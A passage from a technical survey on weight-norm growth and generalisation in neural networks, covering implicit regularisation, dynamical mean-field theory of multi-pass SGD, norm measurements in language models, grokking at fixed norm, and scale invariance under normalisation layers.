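A better norm may not always exist. In linear regression, SGD started from zero tends toward solutions with small norms, and researchers hoped to find a similar rule for networks. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) suggested that no simple norm could describe which solutions gradient descent tends toward, even in multilayer linear networks. Razin and Cohen (2020) proved this using a matrix with four entries in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*.

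A 2×2 matrix is missing its top-left entry, a. Its bottom-right entry is 0 and the other two are 1. The model is a product of two or more matrices, trained by gradient flow to match the three known entries. Setting a to zero would give the completed matrix the smallest Euclidean norm.

Let c be the model's current value for the bottom-right entry. The determinant of the product matrix is ac minus the product of the other two entries. Under gradient flow from a balanced start, meaning that adjacent layers have matching sizes, the determinant never changes sign. If it starts positive, ac stays above the product of the other two entries. As the model fits the data, that product approaches 1 and c approaches zero, so a goes to infinity. When c is 0.01, for example, a is about 100 or more.

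Every norm of the product matrix therefore goes to infinity as the training loss goes to zero. Meanwhile, the matrix approaches rank one, where one row is a multiple of the other. Razin and Cohen suggest that training is better described as a search for low rank. At common random starts, the determinant is positive with probability one half. Their proof that the loss goes to zero covers only two layers starting from a multiple of the identity matrix, but their experiments show the same growth in deeper models.

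The example also works when the known entry is not exactly zero. If it is 0.1, a run that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data must end with a at 10 or more. The only rank-one matrix that fits the data has a = 10, while the one with the smallest Euclidean norm still has a = 0. If the data came from a rank-one matrix, choosing the smallest norm would get the missing entry wrong by 10.

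## Repeated data: norm growth and the onset of overfitting

When SGD reuses stored examples, a generalisation gap can open during training, and the weight norm may help predict when it does. The closed equations for the norm and overlap cannot describe this for nonlinear models, because they assume that each example is independent of the current weights.

Suppose the inputs have d independent coordinates of variance one. In streaming SGD, the output ⟨w, x⟩ on the next example is close to Gaussian, with variance ‖w‖². But after SGD uses an example, w contains a multiple of that example's input. Since ‖x‖² is close to d, a step of size γ/d changes the output on the same example by about −γs, where s is again the slope of the loss. The same step changes the output on a fresh example by only about γs/√d.

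The output on a stored example therefore depends on when SGD previously used it and how large the error was each time. SGD's average update is taken over the outputs on all stored examples, so the current norm and overlap no longer determine it. In least squares, the Volterra equation accounts for the past through earlier values of the loss. Describing a nonlinear model requires the whole distribution of the training outputs.

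### Dynamical mean-field theory

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) supplies that distribution. Physicists developed it for spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions. It follows one typical weight and one typical training example, and replaces the influence of everything else by a random force and a memory of the past. Two functions of time describe the weights, here scaled so that each is of order one:

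- The correlation C(t, s) is the average, over all weights, of a weight's value at time t multiplied by its value at time s. When t = s, it is the squared norm divided by d.
- The response R(t, s) is the change in a weight at time t caused by a small push to that weight at an earlier time s, divided by the size of the push.

These functions determine the distribution of the training outputs. The outputs determine the random force and the memory acting on a weight, which determine C and R. Solving the theory means finding functions that are consistent with each other.

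Linear regression under gradient flow is a simple example. Let e be the difference between a typical weight and its true value, and measure time as γ × steps/d. Then

de/dt = −e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ M(t, s) e(s) ds + u(t)

The first term is the pull toward the true weight that streaming data would give. The second weakens this pull, because the model has already partly fitted the stored examples, so their errors understate how wrong the weights still are. When n is much larger than d, M is close to (d/n)R. The last term, u, is a Gaussian random force that comes from the particular examples in the training set. The solution is

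e(t) = R(t, 0)e(0) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t, s)u(s) ds

With unlimited data, R(t, s) is e^(−(t−s)), so less than 1% of a push remains after five units of time. With n = d, about 25% remains after the same time. With n = d/2, at least half remains forever, because the data leave half of the directions unconstrained.

The squared norm depends on both functions. For n = d, no label noise and a start from zero, the average weight at t = 2.5 is 0.65 times its true value. The squared norm is then 0.55‖β‖², of which 0.43‖β‖² comes from the average and the remaining 0.12‖β‖² comes from the random force, which spreads the weights around their average.

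### Theorems for multi-pass training

Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive the DMFT equations for stochastic gradient flow (also called the stochastic modified equation), whose noise matches the covariance of SGD's updates. Their theorem applies when n and d grow in proportion, and it covers generalised linear models and two-layer networks of fixed width. The input coordinates must be independent but need not be Gaussian, and the derivatives of the loss must be smooth.

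Under these conditions, the distributions of the weights and of the training outputs at any finite set of times converge to the DMFT predictions. The squared norm per coordinate therefore converges too. For linear regression, or with no sampling noise, the result holds over any fixed time horizon. For nonlinear models with noise, Nishiyama and Imaizumi prove it only up to a finite time, though they expect the solution to exist at all times. Their rough estimate of that finite time grows as (n/d)² and shrinks as 1/T², where T is the temperature.

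Two earlier theories are special cases of the DMFT equations. As n/d goes to infinity, SGD rarely draws the same example twice within the relevant time, so the memory vanishes, the random force becomes uncorrelated noise, and the equations reduce to those of streaming SGD. In linear regression, the DMFT equations reduce to the Volterra equations of homogenised SGD.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi also tested the theory on logistic regression with 1,024 weights, 2,048 examples and batches of 10. The predicted training and test error rates agreed well with the average of ten SGD runs at several temperatures, although the theorem does not cover the abrupt change of label at the decision boundary.

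*High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* derives the limit of SGD itself, rather than of stochastic gradient flow, over any fixed number of passes. Each time SGD draws an example, the output on that example jumps. Stochastic gradient flow replaces these jumps with continuous noise of the same mean and variance. The two give the same training and test losses in linear regression, where the losses depend only on that mean and variance, but they generally differ in nonlinear models, even in the high-dimensional limit.

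The SGD equations also support using temperature as a measure of noise. If batches are a vanishing fraction of the training set and time is measured in passes over the data, the limit depends on the learning rate and batch size only through their ratio.

Reusing data can help a model learn as well as overfit. Suppose the label has zero correlation with the true weighted sum ⟨β, x⟩, but knowing the label still changes the expected value of that sum. In the single-index models of the SGD paper, streaming SGD from a random start then keeps zero overlap with β for any number of steps proportional to d. Multi-pass SGD can gain overlap almost immediately. The first visit to an example makes the model's output on that example depend on the label, so the gradient on the second visit contains powers of the label, and some power can correlate with ⟨β, x⟩. This works for most, but not all, choices of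 the model's activation function.

### A network in which only one norm can grow

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, use DMFT to study when overfitting begins. Their network has m hidden units and output

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢφ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)

where φ is the activation function. Every first-layer vector wᵢ keeps length 1 throughout training, so only the second-layer weights aᵢ can grow. Fixing these lengths also removes the rescaling ambiguity in the norm of a ReLU network. The relevant norm is the L1 norm of the second layer, A = (1/m)Σᵢ|aᵢ|.

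The inputs are Gaussian and the labels follow a noisy single-index model, y = g(⟨β, x⟩) + noise of variance σ², where β is a unit vector. Gradient flow minimises half the mean squared error on n = αmd examples. Montanari and Urbani keep α fixed as m grows, so a wider network gets proportionally more data. At α = 0.3, the network has roughly three weights per example. They scale time so that each aᵢ can change by an amount of order one in one unit of time.

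The wᵢ start in random directions and every aᵢ starts at the same value, so by symmetry all units evolve in the same way in the high-dimensional limit. Let a be their common second-layer weight, which equals A when positive, and v their common overlap ⟨wᵢ, β⟩.

### Three periods of training

If a starts at a value of order one, training on the single-index data goes through three periods:

| Time t | Norm A | Training and test loss | Overlap v |
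|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Fall together | Rises |
| Between 1 and m | Grows, but stays far below √m | Training loss falls slowly; test loss stays nearly constant | Stays close to its learned value |
| Order m and later | Reaches order √m | Training loss goes to zero; test loss rises | Falls to order 1/√m |

In the first period, the network learns the direction β, and for large m two equations describe the process:

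dv/dt = αa(1 − v²)[ĝ′(v) − a v h′(v²)]

da/dt = α[ĝ(v) − a h(v²)]

Here h(q) is the average of φ(z₁)φ(z₂) for two standard Gaussian variables z₁ and z₂ with correlation q, and ĝ(q) is the average of φ(z₁)g(z₂). If g and φ are the same function and h′(0) is positive, both v and a tend to 1. The network then reproduces the true function, and its test loss reaches the lowest possible value, σ²/2.

These equations contain no effect of having a finite training set. Adding the first correction in 1/m gives, at large t,

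a(t) ≈ 1 + a\*t/m

where a\* is a positive constant. The norm therefore drifts upward after the network has learned the signal. The correction becomes as large as the original value when t is of order m, which suggests that the first-period equations fail at that point. It cannot describe all of the later growth, because at this rate the norm would take a time of order m^(3/2) to reach √m. Montanari and Urbani expect overfitting to begin at a time proportional to m, but their numerical solutions do not settle the exact scaling.

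In the last period, the network loses the feature it had learned, a process Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". The first-layer vectors turn away from β as the network fits the remaining errors on individual training examples. Test loss is lowest at the end of the first period, so stopping early helps, as it can in linear regression with noisy labels.

### Why the capacity bound fits the timing

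A capacity bound explains why a large gap has to wait for the norm. The network's output is a weighted combination of unit outputs whose absolute weights add up to A. Its ability to match random labels is therefore at most A times that of the best single unit. A single unit has weight norm 1 and inputs of length about √d, so the linear Rademacher bound gives √(d/n), up to a constant that depends on the activation function. For the whole network,

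capacity ≲ A√(d/n) = A/√(αm)

As long as A is of order one, the capacity shrinks as the network widens. It can reach order one only when A reaches order √m. Fitting labels that are pure noise of standard deviation σ requires a capacity of at least σ, so the network's norm must be at least of order σ√(αm).

At α = 0.3 and m = 10,000, √(αm) is about 55, so increasing the norm A from 1 to 10 raises A/√(αm) only from 0.02 to 0.18. With m = 100, the same increase raises it from 0.18 to 1.8. Any warning threshold for the norm should therefore scale with √(n/d), and much of the growth in a wide network can be harmless.

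For squared loss, the gap can grow faster than the capacity because larger outputs can also make the loss steeper. Montanari and Urbani's rigorous bound on the gap is proportional to A²/√m when all the second-layer weights are equal. Both are only upper bounds, so the DMFT solutions provide the evidence that the gap becomes large when A/√m does.

### Training on pure noise

If the labels contain no signal, any fall in training loss below the noise level is overfitting. When a again starts at order one, the network first moves its output toward zero in a time of order one. By times of order √m, the first-layer vectors have rotated substantially and a has changed by an amount of order one, but the training loss has hardly changed. Between times of order √m and m, the norm grows roughly as t/√m. The training loss falls substantially only at times of order m, when the norm reaches order √m.

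The norm thus grows at a rate of about 1/√m on pure noise, but only about 1/m just after the network has learned a signal. A heuristic estimate reproduces both rates. Label noise pushes each first-layer vector with a force of order √(d/n), or 1/√m. On pure noise, nothing opposes this force, so after a time of order √m the vectors have turned far enough that their outputs correlate with the noise at order 1/√m. The second-layer weights then grow at that rate. A signal pulls the vectors back toward β, so they tilt by only about 1/√m, and their correlation with the noise is about 1/√m times 1/√m, or 1/m.

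In the last period, the norm changes slowly and everything else adjusts quickly. Montanari and Urbani tested this by fixing the second-layer weights at c√m and training only the first layer. The training loss closely matches that of the full network when its norm passes the same value. Whether the match is exact for infinitely wide networks is an open question.

This comparison also shows that, for α below 1, the training loss goes to zero if c is above a critical value c\*, but stays above zero however long training continues if c is below it. Above c\*, the time required grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, measured in α. When the second layer is free to change, its norm grows until A/√m is approximately c\* and then stops, unlike under logistic loss on separable data, where the norm keeps growing.

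### Starting with large weights

If a starts at c√m, the network already has enough capacity for a large gap. Small changes in the first-layer weights now have a large effect on the output, as in lazy training. The order of events changes:

1. By times of order 1/m, each first-layer vector has moved by only about 1/√m, but the network has learned the linear part of the target. Training and test loss fall together.
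2. At times of order one, the vectors move much further, but perpendicular to β. The training loss falls while the test loss stays constant, and A barely changes.
3. If c is below the threshold for these data, the training loss stops above zero. At times of order m, A/√m rises to the threshold, the training loss goes to zero and the test loss rises.

In the second period, the gap opens while the norm is almost constant, so when the initial norm is large, a flat norm curve is not evidence against overfitting.

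The test loss in the second period is

½[σ² + V + c²(h(1) − h′(0))]

where V is the variance of the nonlinear part of the target. Suppose that g = φ, h(q) = 0.9q + q²/2 and σ = 0.3, as in one of Montanari and Urbani's examples. Then V = 0.5, and the formula gives:

| Model | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Output always zero | 0.745 |
| Large start, c = 1 | 0.545 |
| Linear part learned, no excess from c | 0.295 |
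| Small start, end of first period | 0.045 |

With the large initialization, the network skips most of the feature learning, and its random nonlinear output adds 0.25 to the loss. In the third period, the same formula approximately describes the rising test loss if we replace c with the current value of A/√m. The risk then increases linearly with the squared norm, so norm growth does measure the damage from overfitting in this case.

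However, we cannot tell from the final norm whether the labels contained anything more to learn. While the vectors move perpendicular to β, the nonlinear part of the target acts as additional noise. The threshold for A/√m is therefore the same as for pure noise of variance σ² + V, which is 0.59 in the example. Networks that start small also end near this threshold, even though they learned the nonlinear part earlier.

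### Proof, approximation and simulation

Montanari and Urbani prove two results about the original network when a starts at order one. The first limits how fast the norm can grow. Gradient flow never increases the training loss, so the errors that drive the second-layer weights stay bounded. Each |aᵢ| is then at most a₀ + a₁t, where a₀ is the starting size and a₁ does not depend on the width. If the activation function is bounded, the gap is at most a constant times

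(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m

The gap therefore stays small as long as t is much smaller than m^(1/4). For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is only 10, whereas DMFT predicts overfitting at times of order 10,000. The proof shows that overfitting is delayed in wide networks, but not that the delay is proportional to m.

The second result justifies the two equations for the first period. For bounded, smooth activation functions, they remain accurate up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3), with an error that vanishes as m and d grow.

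The rest of the account uses an approximation from Montanari and Urbani. Each training example's prediction error is a random function of the weights, and they replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. This leaves the test loss at any given weights unchanged, because the average squared error depends only on the mean and covariance. However, it can change the training loss and so the path the weights take. An exact DMFT for the original network exists, but it is harder to analyse at large m.

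Even for the Gaussian version, the results for the later periods are unproven. Montanari and Urbani solve the DMFT equations numerically at increasing widths, propose how each quantity scales with m, and check that these scalings are consistent with the equations. The curves for different widths nearly coincide after rescaling time by m and the norm by √m.

When ordinary two-layer networks were trained on pure noise with SGD, without the Gaussian approximation, their norm and training loss agreed well with the theory. In simulations on single-index data with d = 200, the norm also grew as training and test loss separated.

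The theory uses gradient flow, so all of its norm growth comes from fitting the stored labels and none from sampling noise. The simulations suggest that this noise did not change the main pattern at the step sizes tested, but they do not show how larger steps or higher temperatures would affect the start of overfitting. The multi-pass theories include sampling noise but do not yet cover long training times. For nonlinear models, the time over which Nishiyama and Imaizumi's guarantee holds also shrinks as the network widens, while the predicted start of overfitting moves later.

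## Norms and generalisation in trained networks

The theorems on norm growth cover linear models and networks with one or two trained layers. For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. Time-course studies track the norm through a single training run, and correlational studies compare the norms and test errors of many finished models. Intervention studies change the norm, or something that controls it, and measure the effect on test performance. Only an intervention can show that the norm itself matters, but most interventions also change other things.

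### Norm growth in language models

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) measured the parameter norm at 104 checkpoints from one training run of T5-base, a transformer language model with 220 million parameters. They measured only the encoder, the half of T5 that reads the input, and left out the word embeddings. The norm grew almost exactly as the square root of the number of training steps, and faster in later layers than in earlier ones. They also trained transformers with 38 million parameters on two small text collections, and the norm grew in every run.

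We would expect the weight norm to grow as the square root of the number of updates if every update had the same length and were perpendicular to the current weights, because each would add the same amount to the squared norm. Sampling noise acts this way in a linear model, but learning can also produce perpendicular updates. In T5, the length of the updates changed little late in training, and the cosine of the angle between update and weights rose to about 0.15 early on before falling towards zero. Merrill and colleagues take these measurements as support for this explanation of square-root growth. The evidence is not decisive, because even a small cosine matters when the weight vector is much longer than the update. If it is ten times as long, a cosine of 0.05 adds as much to the squared norm as the perpendicular part of the update does.

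The T5 data record the norm over time but not the generalisation gap. The paper argues that norm growth can reduce one kind of capacity. As all the weights grow in proportion, attention (the mechanism that selects which words to use) approaches a hard choice of the best-matching positions. A network in this saturated state can carry out fewer kinds of computation than the full family of networks, even though a norm-based bound on its capacity would be larger.

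Distance from initialisation grew more slowly in earlier experiments. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) investigated why networks trained with large batches often do worse on test data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they found that the distance grows as the logarithm of the number of updates. The norm of a linear classifier follows the same law on separable data. Large batches give fewer updates per pass through the data, and Hoffer and colleagues removed the disadvantage by adapting the training schedule, including training for longer. The extra updates moved the weights further and test performance improved, so the greater distance was not a sign of overfitting here, though it may not have caused the improvement.

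The survey also describes experiments in which small-batch training ended three to ten times as far from the initial weights as large-batch training. A single logarithmic curve for both batch sizes could not produce so large a ratio, since going from 3,125 updates to 100,000, for example, raises the logarithm by only 43%. Batch size probably also changes the scale of the curve.

Measurements from 2026 show that growth often stops. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released a language model with 1.6 billion parameters along with its checkpoints from throughout training. They trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with AdamW, a common optimiser that includes weight decay. The norms of different parts followed different courses:

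| Weights | Course of the norm |
|---|---|
| Attention queries and keys | Stop growing at 120–180 billion tokens |
| Attention values | Grow throughout, but more and more slowly |
| Input embedding, without weight decay | Levels off near 250 billion tokens |
| Output layer | Peaks near 100 billion tokens, then falls |

Over the same run, the loss on held-out text fell steadily, from 2.70 at 100 billion tokens to 2.58 at the end. No document appeared twice in training, although some near-duplicates remained, so the norm growth is unlikely to reflect memorisation of repeated examples. The query and key norms are even less informative about capacity, because the model rescales every query and key to a fixed size. Multiplying all the weights that produce them by ten would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

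*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracks the typical size of weights in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the typical size of the attention output weights peaked near step 10,000 and then fell by 46%. In the largest, with 6.9 billion, it was still rising at the last checkpoint. Norm growth also depends on the optimiser, since the norm curves in *MuonGS* (2026) range from flat to steeply rising depending on how each method controls the norm. Other transformers therefore need not show the square-root growth found in T5 with its training recipe.

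### Ranking thousands of networks

A time course cannot show whether models with larger norms generalise worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers. They varied the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, and tested how well more than 40 measures, including many norms, predicted the generalisation gap.

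Jiang and colleagues score a measure by taking the share of all network pairs that it ranks in the right order and subtracting the share that it ranks in the wrong order, so random guessing scores zero. A high score can be misleading, because the measure may only reflect one influential setting. In their data, a measure that ranked networks by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.36, which means ranking 68% of pairs correctly. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. On this average, the depth-based measure scores only 0.11.

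Many norm-based measures did worse than guessing, particularly when the training procedure added randomness. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which appears in well-known generalisation bounds, had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap. Measures of sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, did best overall. The study varied the training settings directly but not the norms, so its evidence about norms is correlational.

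An average can also hide a complete failure. A measure that is always right in nine situations and always wrong in one has an average error of only 10%. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judged each measure by its worst situation. They trained networks on the same two image collections, varied width, depth, learning rate and training-set size, and compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. No measure did better than chance by this standard, because each one always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of setting.

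Norm-based measures were better than the others at predicting the effect of changing the learning rate. Most measures worked well when the training-set size changed, but all of them worked poorly when width and depth changed. Success with training-set size does not imply that the norms shrink as data are added, because a bound may also divide the norm by √n.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a linear classifier, to explain why a norm can predict error without causing it. Training finds the max-margin vector, which is short if the classes are far apart. Wide separation also makes the classifier likely to do well on new data, so a short vector predicts low error. But rescaling the vector after training doesn't change the error rate.

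### How small changes in training reverse the trend

Later work tests whether the measures stay stable when test error does. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm. This norm tracked test loss well in the two-layer networks of Wang and colleagues.

With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was near 10⁵ for small training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, gave path norms near 0.1 at the same learning rate, with no steady trend. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ for small training sets, and it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely differed between the three set-ups.

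Once the network classified every training image correctly, the path norm drifted down under SGD with momentum but kept rising under Adam at the same learning rate. In another experiment with wrong labels, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the relation between the path norm and the amount of label noise.

Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser affects which of the many solutions that fit the training data the network reaches. In linear regression, a given norm can keep changing as data are added or level off, depending on which interpolating solution training selects. This explanation is plausible for ResNet-50, but their experiments do not establish it.

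One objection is that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser can change what a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, but want a measure to respond only when the predictions change. Stability alone does not make a measure good either. The number of parameters was among the most stable measures in their tests because training does not change it.

### Learning rate, stopping rule and dataset size

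These results are easier to understand if we separate the ways a training setting can affect both the norm and the test error.

The learning rate affects the weight norm and the test error through different mechanisms. In Sclocchi and Wyart's perceptron, the temperature changes the norm but not the test error, while in their image classifiers it could also raise or lower the test error. Networks trained at different learning rates can therefore show a positive correlation between norm and test error, a negative one or none, even if the norm itself has no effect on the error.

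The stopping rule matters because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as outputs grow, even after every prediction is right. For a linear classifier whose direction has settled, reducing the logistic loss on an example from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires raising its margin from 4.6 to 9.2, which doubles the norm. If all networks train for the same number of epochs, those that fit faster will have larger norms for this reason alone. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network to the same cross-entropy loss. But some networks then train for much longer than others, and training time can affect both the norm and the generalisation gap.

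Dataset size can reverse the sign of the correlation between norm and test error. More data increased the distance from initialisation but lowered the test error in Nagarajan and Kolter's deep networks, whereas wrong labels raised both the norm and the test error in the kernel experiments of Belkin and colleagues. If experiments of both kinds were pooled, the sign of the correlation would depend on how many of each there were.

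### Changing the scale of the network

An intervention, such as changing the scale at which training starts, can avoid some of this confounding. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, multiplied the output of standard image classifiers by a constant c and adjusted the learning rate to match. For a two-layer ReLU network, they prove that changing c is essentially equivalent to changing the size of the initial weights. A small c leads to feature learning, and a large c to lazy training.

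All the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy, but their test accuracy varied with c and was highest at an intermediate value. In one network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, tuning c raised the best test accuracy from 53.6% to 59.8%. In the two-layer theory, a large starting scale leads to overfitting, while a very small one makes the units align too closely with a direction set by the particular training sample.

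This intervention changes the starting scale and shows that a smaller scale is not always better. It does not isolate the effect of the norm later in training, because the starting scale also changes which features the network learns.

### Grokking and the norm account

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. It often appears in modular addition, where the network is trained on some of the p² sums of two numbers modulo a prime p and has to predict the rest. Since fitting and generalisation happen at different times, researchers can look for what changes between them.

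In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that the change is a fall in the weight norm. As *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarises the account, a network with large weights can easily overfit the training set, and weight decay then slowly moves it towards smaller norms, where solutions that generalise lie. If weight decay λ and learning rate η shrink the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, halving the norm takes about 0.69/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, this is about 690 steps for λ = 1 and 6,900 for λ = 0.1.

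Some measurements of the norm during training fit this account. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises, and argues that the fall is sufficient for grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared six configurations on modular addition. The five networks of the same width had an average root-mean-square weight of 0.022 (standard deviation 0.003) when they grokked, although they took very different times to reach that point. This agreement is only a correlation, and a common cause such as weight decay could produce it.

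Grokking does not always require the weight norm to fall. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay grokked while its norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found the same with Adam.

The 2023 paper attributes the delay to a late switch from lazy training, which is enough to fit the training data, to feature learning. In experiments, changing the output scale could make grokking more pronounced or eliminate it, which supports this explanation. *Two Speeds of Learning* also explains the delay without a falling norm. It separates the learning of internal representations from that of the readout, the final layer that turns them into predictions, and notes that a weight norm carries no information about how the representations are organised.

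### Grokking at a fixed norm

The strongest test so far holds the norm constant. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first trained small networks on modular addition without constraining the norm. For modulus p = 59, the norm at grokking was about 55 and varied by only 1–2% as the share of sums used for training increased from 30% to 65%.

They then repeated the runs from the same starting points. After the network had fitted its training data but before it grokked, they began rescaling all the weight matrices by a common factor after every step to keep the total norm fixed. This rescaling also cancels almost all the effect of weight decay, which shrinks the matrices by a common factor. The table gives the fixed norm relative to the norm at which an unrestricted run grokked, for a two-layer network and for a small attention model without layer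 normalisation.

| Relative norm | Median steps to grok, two-layer network | Median steps to grok, attention model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so grokking requires neither a falling norm nor a particular norm value. But each 10% increase in relative norm roughly doubled the grokking delay in the two-layer network and multiplied it by nearly five in the attention model. The delay grew less steeply at higher norms. If a run stopped after 20,000 steps, a high norm could seem to prevent grokking when it only postponed it.

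A larger norm also makes each step smaller relative to the weights, which could slow learning. This does not seem to explain the delay in the two-layer network. Raising the relative norm from 0.85 to 1.30, a factor of 1.5, lengthened the delay by a factor of about 19, while an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened it by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

The effect has limits. Rescaling the weights once and then letting training continue changed the delay before generalisation by no more than about 15%. The speed-up at low norms was no greater than stronger weight decay would give, so only the delay at high norms is clearly separate from the effect of weight decay. In a model with layer normalisation, which rescales internal signals to a standard size, fixing the norm of any one group of weights had only a weak effect. The delay at high norms did not fully reappear on sparse parity,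 a task that depends on a few of many input bits. These results concern when a network generalises and do not imply that a smaller norm gives a better final predictor.

### The norm-hierarchy theory and Waterbirds

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, extend the norm account from grokking to shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. The theory assumes that a network first fits its data with a shortcut at squared norm V₁, and that a solution based on the real features exists at a smaller squared norm V₂. Near the shortcut solution the loss gradient is close to zero, so weight decay shrinks the squared norm by a constant factor per step. The time to get from V₁ to V₂ is then

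delay ∝ (1/(ηλ)) log(V₁/V₂)

Squaring the ratio of the norms doubles the delay, and doubling the weight decay halves it. This logarithmic law describes how long the norm takes to fall when it is free to do so. It is compatible with the exponential law of Truong and colleagues, which describes the delay when the norm cannot fall. But the experiments at fixed norm show that networks can generalise without a fall in the norm.

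The paper's theory depends on shortcuts having the larger norm, which its main theorem assumes. But one of its arguments for why training finds the shortcut first contradicts this by assuming that shortcuts have the smaller norm.

The experiments vary weight decay, which changes the norm along with much else. In one, Truong and Truong added borders to CIFAR-10 images, whose colour matched the class 95% of the time, then tested a small convolutional network on images without borders. With weak weight decay, the norm hardly fell from its peak and accuracy was 58–69%. With intermediate decay, the norm fell by up to 22%, but accuracy was only 55–58%. Strong decay cut accuracy to 26–44%. The delay did not scale as 1/λ either.

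A larger network, ResNet-18, gave more favourable results when it used batch normalisation, which standardises internal signals across each batch. Its accuracy was highest, at 78%, with intermediate decay. With group normalisation, which standardises signals within each image, the norm followed a similar curve and fell by 67%, compared with 66% for batch normalisation, but accuracy was only 50.5%.

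The clearest failure came on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A network that relies on the background does badly on birds shown against the other background. Truong and Truong increased weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, which reduced the final squared norm from 937 to 276, but accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background stayed between about 7% and 9%. At the highest weight decay, the norm fell by 56% during training, and there was no sign that the network had stopped relying on the background.

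Truong and Truong attribute this to a lack of "clean norm separation", meaning that the norm does not distinguish shortcut solutions from those based on real features. On Waterbirds, the background affects features at every level of the network, so shrinking the weights does not selectively remove its influence. But checking for clean separation requires another way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, which could be used to measure a network's reliance on the shortcut without using the norm.

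## The norm as a control on the effective learning rate

The weight norm can affect training even when it has no effect on a model's predictions. A step of fixed length turns a long weight vector through a smaller angle than a short one, so a growing norm slows training in the same way as a falling learning rate. The norm may therefore matter because it changes the effective learning rate, and its growth need not reflect growing capacity.

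### Scale invariance

Because a normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, multiplying all the weights just before it by a positive constant c has no effect on the network's predictions:

loss(cw) = loss(w) for every c > 0

Weights with this property are scale-invariant. Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *AdamP*, count about 92% of the parameters of ResNet-50 as scale-invariant.

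Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

⟨w, ∇loss⟩ = 0

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights. This holds for the loss on each batch, so it applies to the sampling noise as well as the average gradient. By Pythagoras' theorem, one step of plain SGD with step size η gives

new ‖w‖² = old ‖w‖² + η²‖∇loss‖²

Plain SGD can only increase the norm of scale-invariant weights. In least squares, the gradient can offset the growth caused by noise, but with scale-invariant weights even a noiseless step increases the norm.

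The rescaling symmetry of a ReLU unit v·max(0, ⟨u, x⟩), which multiplies u by c and divides v by c, has a weaker effect. Differentiating the loss with respect to c gives ⟨u, ∂loss/∂u⟩ = v·∂loss/∂v, so under gradient flow ‖u‖² and v² change by equal amounts. Both can rise or fall, but their difference stays fixed.

Momentum makes the norm of scale-invariant weights grow faster. Each update includes past gradients, which the weights have already moved along, so the update is no longer perpendicular to the weights. Heo and colleagues show that, for updates of equal length, a momentum parameter of 0.9 eventually multiplies the growth in squared norm by 19.

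### From step size to angle

A short step perpendicular to the weights turns them by about its length divided by ‖w‖, in radians. For SGD, the length of the step also depends on the norm, because doubling scale-invariant weights halves their gradient. Doubling the norm therefore cuts the angle to a quarter. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so doubling the norm only halves the angle. The effective learning rate is

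- η/‖w‖² for SGD
- η/‖w‖ for Adam and similar methods

If all the weights are scale-invariant, doubling the initial weights and quadrupling SGD's step size leaves the predictions unchanged throughout training.

Without weight decay, norm growth acts as a learning-rate schedule. Suppose the gradient has constant length g when the weights are rescaled to norm 1. Summing the squared steps gives a squared norm of about ηg√(2t) after t steps, once the growth outweighs the starting value. The effective learning rate is then 1/(g√(2t)), which no longer depends on η because a larger step size makes the weights grow enough to cancel its effect. For Adam-like methods, square-root norm growth like that in T5 also makes the effective learning rate fall as 1/√t.

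### The norm at which weight decay balances growth

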